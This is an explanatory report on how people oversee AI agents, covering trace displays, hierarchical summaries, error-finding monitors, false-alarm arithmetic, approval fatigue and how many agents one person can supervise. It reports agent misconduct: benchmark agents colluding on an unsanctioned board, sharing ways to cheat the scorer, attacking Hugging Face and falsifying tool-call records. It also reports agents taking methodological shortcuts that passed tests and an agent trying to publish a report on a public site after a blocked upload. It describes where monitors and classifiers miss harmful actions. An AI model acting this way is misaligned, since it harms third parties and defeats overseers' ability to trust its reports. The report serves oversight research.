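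In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard trace, which lists every step and adds summaries and screenshots. They could edit the plan or take over at any time. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

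In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. In six of the aquarium calculations, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

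The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A "citation" display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and ticked each one the agent had satisfied. Below them, it listed the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available too. With each display, each participant judged two wrong answers and one right one.

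| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best and was the most popular, but it led to only six fewer wrong judgements than the flowchart. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants could answer "insufficient information", which counted as correct on some tasks.

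For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and symbols showed whether the agent had met a requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

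The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. For example, among people who accepted a wrong answer, confidence averaged 3.64 out of 7 with the standard trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the spread of about 1.34 gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction.

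| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The new interface made people faster when they found an error and more confident when they missed one, but it hardly changed how often they were right. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the standard trace and the new interface, so the two additional correct judgements came from accepting right answers. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues with unmanned vehicles, a fuller display also helped people accept good advice but did little to help them reject bad advice.

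The study is too small to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which allows for moderate harm or a large benefit. The interval for the time saved on wrong answers includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence starts barely above zero, at 0.01, and is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The researchers wrote all the requirements and highlights by hand, and software that did this would make mistakes.

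### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. A reasonable-looking process is good evidence that the agent had a sensible plan, but poor evidence that it carried the plan out correctly. For example, "Open the recipe site, find the tuna appetizers, save them to a file" could describe either a complete search or one that missed half the page.

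The flowchart probably encouraged this mistake because it showed the steps but not how the agent had performed them. For the deletion agent, it would read "find inactive accounts, export invoices, delete accounts", and every box would look right. Unlike the flowchart, the specification could list "inactive means no login for 12 months" as an assumption, and a manager who knows about yearly subscriptions might object.

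Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ticked a requirement in the specification whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. The ticks therefore made the agent's account look more convincing, and the researchers suspect that they contributed to the misplaced confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

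Several participants wanted to know what the agent had not done, including which sources it had skipped and what it had looked for but not found. Traces seldom list this. Some participants still wanted a search engine to look for missing information themselves. The deletion agent's overseer would similarly need access to the billing records.

### Good results from bad methods

Checking the answer isn't always enough either. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. The fly it picked had an unusually full record, and its speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the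 result fell within the test's tolerance and passed.

A review of the run revealed the shortcut, and Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The deletion agent would make a similar mistake if it checked the billing status of one account and assumed the other 399 were the same. A graph could show this as a single billing lookup behind 400 deletions. But if the agent had written a script that did all of this, the graph might show only one action, and someone would have to read the code.

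Ryo described another error that is even harder to see. An agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The analysis can involve both Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks the difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

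Ryo looked for a few signs that the analysis still matched the animal's behaviour, rather than trying to follow everything the agent did. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a plot should rise and fall in turn. This check can catch data from the wrong part of the body, but would probably miss a shift of one frame, which needs a separate check. Similarly, a manager overseeing the deletion agent can quickly check that the number of current subscribers among the deleted accounts is zero.

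### Reconstructing an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events.

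They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The board began on July 8, mostly with questions and requests for help. Agents then increasingly shared ways to cheat on the benchmark, and the attack grew out of that work on July 11. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

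The reasoning text gave the investigators evidence about the agents' motives. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators could have seen the intrusion from a record of commands alone, but they would have been much less certain of its purpose.

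To find out how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts had short gaps, and some ended early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

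Agents had deliberately falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a thorough falsification might go undetected. The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had altered messages or logs afterwards, although they thought it unlikely that the message records had changed much. An agent's trace is therefore better evidence when the agent can't change it.

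Other questions were outside the agreed scope, so the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. They couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

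This investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to share its records. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations set three conditions for adopting an agent: access to incident logs, rules on how long to keep them, and the right to an independent assessment. A company that rents its deletion agent would need these terms in its contract, because the developer may hold the only copy of the reasoning text.

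Even with good access, the three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected one.

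## Summarising long runs and deciding when to alert a person

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on one incident. A company whose agents finish thousands of runs a day can't give each run that much time, and most runs contain nothing worth reading. Its overseers depend on software to shorten the traces, look for errors and choose which cases a person should see.

### Summaries of summaries

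In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Checking one interaction at a time would miss some misuse of this ability. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and often a reviewer can tell which only by looking at many requests together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's response.

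A language model first summarises each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then summarise them together, usually for one user at a time. The second summary describes the pattern of use, rates its potential harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the pattern looks harmful then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

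The account-deletion agent might delete 400 accounts in 40 runs of ten. The summary "Deleted ten inactive accounts" looks harmless for each run. A summary of all 40 runs could show that 90 of the 400 customers had current subscriptions, but only if the run summaries recorded billing status. The model that writes the overall summary does not read the traces, so a reviewer can find details missing from the run summaries only by following a link back to the traces.

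Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful. At that rate, the inputs to a second-stage summary of 200 interactions would include about eight summaries with major inaccuracies. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage summaries highly reliable in practice, though their reliability was harder to measure. Their reviewers opened the originals when a summary pointed to harm, so they could miss harmful use that a summary made look innocent.

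*Transect* (2026) applies a similar idea to single long runs. It divides a transcript into phases and smaller groups of turns, describes each group and records which turns it covers. It leaves the reviewer to judge the agent's performance.

People still have to read some traces in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading a random sample, along with runs that had tool errors, runs that came close to a step limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. To understand a particular event, it can be more helpful to read the five turns before and after it than the whole transcript.

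### What to leave out

A longer summary preserves more information but takes more effort to read. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put this trade into mathematical form. Let X be the full details, Y what the reader needs to know, and Z the simplified version the reader gets. The best Z maximises

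I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how much Z reveals about what matters, and the second measures how complex Z is. The weight β sets the penalty for complexity.

Suppose the agent's accounts are European or American, with or without a subscription, and all four combinations are equally common. The overseer needs to know only whether an account has a subscription, which is one bit.

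| The summary groups accounts by | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region and subscription | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β |
| Subscription | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Region | 0 | 1 | −β |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any β between 0 and 1, the best summary groups accounts by subscription. Above 1, the penalty for keeping that one bit exceeds its value, so the best summary doesn't distinguish between accounts. With more kinds of account, raising β would gradually merge those that are similar in the relevant respect.

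Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. In one experiment, participants saw a simplified map of a five-by-five grid in which every square had a value. The map merged the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by value and others by an irrelevant property, such as column, so two equally complex maps could differ greatly in usefulness. Participants then ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the most valuable route and rated their workload. A second experiment used colours instead of squares. Each experiment had usable data from 45 participants.

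To measure the information each map lost, the researchers replaced the first term of the formula with distortion, the average squared error in predicting the true values from the map. In the grid experiment, greater distortion went with worse rankings (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for two kinds of grid) and worse routes (−0.68 and −0.63). Workload rose with complexity in one kind of grid (0.53), but in the other the correlation was 0.23, which could be due to chance.

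The results for colours were weaker. Distortion was still associated with worse rankings (−0.47 and −0.40), but it was not reliably related to the quality of the routes, possibly because participants saw the simplified colours separately from the grid where they drew the route and had to translate between the two. Complexity increased workload in both experiments once the analysis pooled each person's answers and allowed for differences between people.

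The theory is most useful when designers know what the reader needs. Sanneman and colleagues had the true values and used them to build the best maps, but an overseer looking for an unforeseen mistake can't specify Y in advance. If the designers of the deletion summary decide that region is what matters, the formula will favour a summary that drops subscription status, whatever the value of β. Links back to the trace partly fix this by letting a reader recover details the designers thought irrelevant.

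### How well models find errors

Software can also search a trace for errors, which is easier when someone specifies what to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that takes a list of criteria and decides whether the agent met each one during a run. One model makes small queries to the trace and to the files and data the agent left behind, then proposes claims and cites the evidence for each. A separate component checks each claim against its source. It compares exact values mechanically and passes interpretations to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and it gives the reader a receipt listing those claims.

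In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report, and the agent replies that it has done so. Sauron finds $1,147 of Amazon purchases in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved, so the report fails that criterion.

On 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, 94% of the failures Sauron reported were real, and it found 97% of the real ones. In a second test with planted faults, it detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of matching clean runs. Without access to the trace, Sauron's combined accuracy score fell from 0.96 to 0.81 in a smaller test. Reading the whole trace at once, instead of making small queries, improved the score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

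Sauron's verdicts differed from the human judges' on 65 criteria, and in all but three cases the difference was over how to read the criterion, not over the evidence. This is impressive, although all of these runs came from one personal-assistant agent. Sauron also depends on someone writing the right criteria. It could easily check "no current subscriber lost an account", but a manager who had thought of that rule could have put it in the agent's instructions.

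Finding errors without such a list is harder. The best-known test is TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 148 traces of agents doing research or fixing software, in which people marked 841 errors. A method has to name the type of each error and find the span (a single model call or tool call) where it occurred. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Right span, research | Right span and type, research | Right span, software | Right span and type, software |
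|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once (2025) | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, one span at a time | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace at once | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sauron | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The first three rows come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from Sanayei and colleagues (October 2026). In both papers, the same model did much better when the method broke the trace into smaller pieces. Some traces, including 23% of the software traces, were too long for GPT-5.4 to read at once.

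The two papers use different measures, so their scores don't show that GPT-5.4 reading one span at a time beats GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron. Madvil and colleagues measure the share of reported errors that match a human label, while Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of labelled errors that the method found. A method that reported one obvious error per trace could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

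The human labels have flaws too. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid inputs. The annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and the model call in the next two, although the cause was the same. Even a perfect error-finder would therefore lose points on TRAIL. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that all of its labels belong to completed traces, so the scores don't show how early a monitor could catch a mistake during a live run.

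### Scores that need no reading

Other tests measure whether a method can find the one step at which a run went wrong. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time on the data they tested. Most of the failing agents in their main collection had simply given up, and by convention such failures are labelled at the point where the agent stopped. Replay could confirm which step put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

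A high score can therefore come from the way people label failures. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that a trained error-finder identified the exact step in 82% of runs on new kinds of task. On agent software it had not been trained on, it scored 49%, the same as the last-step rule. Another method, in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), averaged 34% across several kinds of task and 24% on software runs of about 120 steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which guessing a fixed position does not work and some runs contain no error.

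Testing monitors on error-free runs reveals which ones flag everything. When Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B, a mid-sized open model, whether each run had failed, it answered yes for 99% of them.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

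0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alerts

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 84 hours, the work of more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, f has far more influence on the result than d:

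| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 1,010 | 1.0% | 84 hours |
| 95% | 0.1% | 109 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 0.01% | 19.5 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

Sauron caught 97% of planted faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the runs without one. These rates are excellent for a test in which half of the runs contain a fault. If they applied to single actions here, they would give about 2,000 alerts a day, only one in 200 of them real, which would be unworkable without a further filter.

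One such filter is a second, more careful monitor that examines only the alerts from the first. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 59 alerts remain, which take five hours to review. However, the two monitors together miss 1.5 harmful actions a day instead of 0.5. The calculation assumes that the second monitor can detect the first one's mistakes, but if both misclassify the same harmless command, the false alarm will remain.

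Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a monitor to rank runs for review, so that people start with the most suspicious and go as far down the list as time permits. *EviSearch* (2026) gives an example in which two agents extract data from clinical trials and a person checks the entries on which they disagree. Those entries made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors, so the review missed the other 60%. It still raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing a random sample of the same size raised it to only 93.0%.

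### Alerts based on the plan

False alarms were a problem long before language models. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. They thought such a rate would make a monitor useless in fast-moving operations. Their software assisted people in charge of either army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles or small groups of robots.

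The software used the team's plan to decide which events mattered, since a delay might matter under one plan but not another. A plan implies expectations, such as where each member should be at a given time, what each action should achieve and which resources should be available. The software compared incoming reports with these expectations and could raise an alert when an expectation was not met, or when it predicted that one would not be. If a robot was falling steadily behind schedule, the software could alert the operator before the robot missed its deadline.

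For the deletion agent, this type of monitor would check that the invoice file exists and is complete before the first deletion. It would also detect if the number of accounts exceeded the 400 in the approved plan.

To avoid flooding the operator, Wilkins and colleagues separated the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it could influence a decision, but worthless if the operator already knows it. The value of an alert also depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. A useful report may not justify an alert while the operator is dealing with something more urgent. A reminder of a fact the operator learned yesterday has little value as information, but may justify an alert just before a decision that depends on it.

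Nobody could list all the possible decisions and their payoffs to calculate these values exactly, so the software sorted possible alerts into a few priority levels using rules developed with military experts. It based the priority on the plan, the age and source of the report, and an estimate of what the operator already knew. Operators could adjust the thresholds, which could also change with the task, so that only the most important alerts appeared at busy times.

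Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted, which is a good result, but it doesn't count the alerts the software should have raised and didn't. A monitor based on the plan also misses whatever the plan leaves out, such as the rule about subscribers that was missing from the deletion plan. Wilkins and colleagues partly addressed this by letting people add "reporting requirements" for events the operator should hear about even if they don't affect the plan. For example, a manager could ask to hear about any deletion of an account that made a payment in the past year.

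### Giving the agent time to recover

An alert about a real error may be unnecessary if the agent is about to fix it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents recover from their own errors, using their dataset ReInBench, which contains 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one. Of 1,403 errors, the agents recovered from 725 without help.

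The agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors on desktop tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively.

An overseer who steps in at the first sign of a desktop error will therefore often interrupt an agent that needed no help. Waiting two steps makes this less likely. Of the errors that agents eventually fix, at least half are fixed by then, so agents would fix at most about 38% of those that remain. If an error is still there after a few steps, there is a good case for an alert.

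Waiting to alert a person is sensible only if the agent can still undo the damage, which rules it out for deletions. An overseer should also not take one recovery as a sign that the whole run is going well. Agents completed 60% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none.

Predicting whether the agent will recover from an error might work better than a fixed wait. Duan and colleagues trained a monitor to do this from the agent's last few steps. For the three models they tested, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would not fix, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test whether acting on these predictions helped agents finish more tasks, and the models were older than today's leading ones.

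Another option is to warn the agent before alerting a person. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, trained on past runs, that examines each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the action looks like a mistake, the agent receives a warning and chooses again. The detector classified actions correctly 62 to 93% of the time, depending on the task and the agent, and the warnings raised success rates by an average of 14.69%. A false alarm uses some computation instead of taking five minutes of a person's time. The tasks were simulated household chores, text games and travel planning, where a wrong action does no lasting harm.

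### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before every command or file change rather than relying on a monitor to choose when to interrupt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In data from August 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they give plans more thought. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

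Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

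The testers also caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. A person who approves commands one at a time may therefore be a poor backup for an automated check, even though the two are different kinds of reviewer.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. But people chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

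The usual remedy is to have the agent ask a person only before seriously harmful or irreversible acts. Claude Code's classifier allows routine actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do.

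The weakness is that software has to recognise which actions could do serious damage, and the command alone may not show this. Resetting a code project to an earlier version is harmless if the developer has saved everything but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Anthropic had to give its classifier information about unsaved changes so it could distinguish these cases. The user isn't asked about anything the classifier misses. In tests with deliberately difficult attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements.

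Asking less often may not make people careful enough either, since even testers who had seen few requests approved most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the deletion agent, that would mean one request before the first deletion instead of 400.

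## Overseeing agents that are too fast or too many to follow

If agents ask for approval less often, one person can supervise more of them. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers tried to work out how many robots a single operator could manage, a number they called the fan-out.

### An estimate from robotics

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) is based on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. For the account-deletion agent, neglect time would be the length of a run, and interaction time would be the time it takes to check the result and start the next run.

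Suppose a run lasts 30 minutes and a check takes 6. While one agent works, the overseer has time to check five others, so she can supervise six in total. In general,

agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended / time each check takes) + 1

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives the same formula from the share of attention each robot demands. One agent needs 6 minutes out of every 36, or a sixth of the overseer's time, so six agents take all of it and leave no time for breaks or surprises. Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should oversee only four agents.

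Agents also spend time waiting for the overseer, who may be busy with another agent or may not notice that this one has finished. She then has to remember what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays to the time each check takes. If waiting and reorientation take 4 minutes, the estimate falls from 6 agents to 30 / (6 + 4) + 1 = 4, before allowing her any slack.

The estimate drops sharply when agents become much faster. Suppose an agent does a day's work in 20 minutes and she needs 40 minutes to check it. The formula gives 20 / 40 + 1 = 1.5, so she can supervise one agent but not two. This assumes that the agent stops while she checks. If it starts its next task at once, it finishes two tasks for every one she reviews, and a single agent needs two overseers.

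Making the agents faster therefore reduces how many she can supervise, unless checking gets faster too. A display that cut the check from 40 minutes to 5 would raise the estimate to five agents, provided she still caught the errors.

The formula assumes the agents are identical and independent. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with the others. An agent that needs attention every 5 minutes can't share an overseer with one that takes 6 minutes to check.

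A bigger problem is that neglect time is hard to know for an agent that fails silently. When a simple robot hits a wall, it stops, and the operator can see that. An agent that adopts the 12-month rule in its second minute keeps working for the remaining 28 minutes and reports success. The formula therefore estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than she can prevent from doing harm.

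### Tests of the formula

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with people who steered simulated robots through mazes to find targets. All the robots had the same controls, but some were more capable than others. In one test, eight people competed for cash prizes, with 18 robots available in each maze.

| Robot | Average number active at once | Average activity time | Computed effort per robot |
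|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

Olsen and Wood used a version of the formula that divides the time a robot stays active by the effort of directing it. Most of that effort was mental, so they couldn't measure it and had to calculate it from the formula they were testing. All three types of robot had the same controls, so the effort should have been the same for each. The differences between the calculated values were not statistically significant, which supports the formula, but only indirectly.

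When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average number of active robots fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long aircraft waited for attention when twelve people, most of them with military or pilot experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour missions. Waits averaged 264 seconds when operators didn't realise an aircraft needed them, 82 seconds while they solved problems, and 35 seconds when aircraft waited their turn. Including these waits lowered the operators' predicted capacity by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

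The smallest drop, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with that version, people lost track of what the aircraft were doing. The experiment was small, with three people for each version of the software. It shows that the waits are long, but the reduced capacities are calculations that were not tested, because everyone had four aircraft.

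### How far people fall behind

Adults read non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so a 200,000-word trace takes one person about 14 hours to read. If an agent produced a trace that long every 30 minutes, 28 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

Reaction time is a separate limit, because a script can delete 400 accounts in less than a second. People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a signal they expect, but judging whether something is wrong takes much longer. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students needed about 11 seconds to choose between two vehicles.

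Agents now do enough work for these limits to matter. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The agent itself may finish far sooner. Models succeed at tasks of that length half the time, so someone still has to find out which results are wrong.

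OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, writes the investor Tunguz (2026). The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from $14 in late March (Tunguz, 2026) to more than $600 by mid-August (Fortune, 2026) and $2,400 in October (OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, November 2026). Spending is an imperfect measure of how much there is to review, since longer reasoning and more expensive models also raise it. But spending rose about 170-fold in seven months, while the researchers' working day stayed the same length.

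*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that while an agent works, some developers use the spare time to supervise agents on other tasks and others do something unrelated.

Many deployed agents are still slow enough to follow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

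### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively when necessary, even though the automation needs less correction. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch an automated system's failures. Participants flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched for engine faults that an automated detector missed. They caught 33% of these faults when the detector's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who had no other tasks missed hardly any. Constant reliability and competing tasks both seem to make failures harder to catch, and someone who supervises several dependable agents has to cope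 with both.

Later evidence fits this pattern. Across 18 experiments, people generally did better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. The trade-off was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as agents do. Few of the participants were experts, and the result for failures came from nine experiments.

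There is less evidence on language-model agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that nearly all the experimental evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

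A more reliable agent can still be safer overall, even if its overseer becomes less vigilant. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month and its overseer catches 82% of them, so 18 get through. A better version makes 50 errors, but she watches it less closely and catches only 33%, so about 34 get through. If the better version made only 10 errors, about 7 would get through. With the detection rates from 1993, errors have to fall by nearly three quarters before fewer of them get through.

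Gegoff's 2023 experiment casts doubt on Van de Merwe and colleagues' hope that transparent displays could ease the conundrum without losing the benefits of automation.

### Knight Capital

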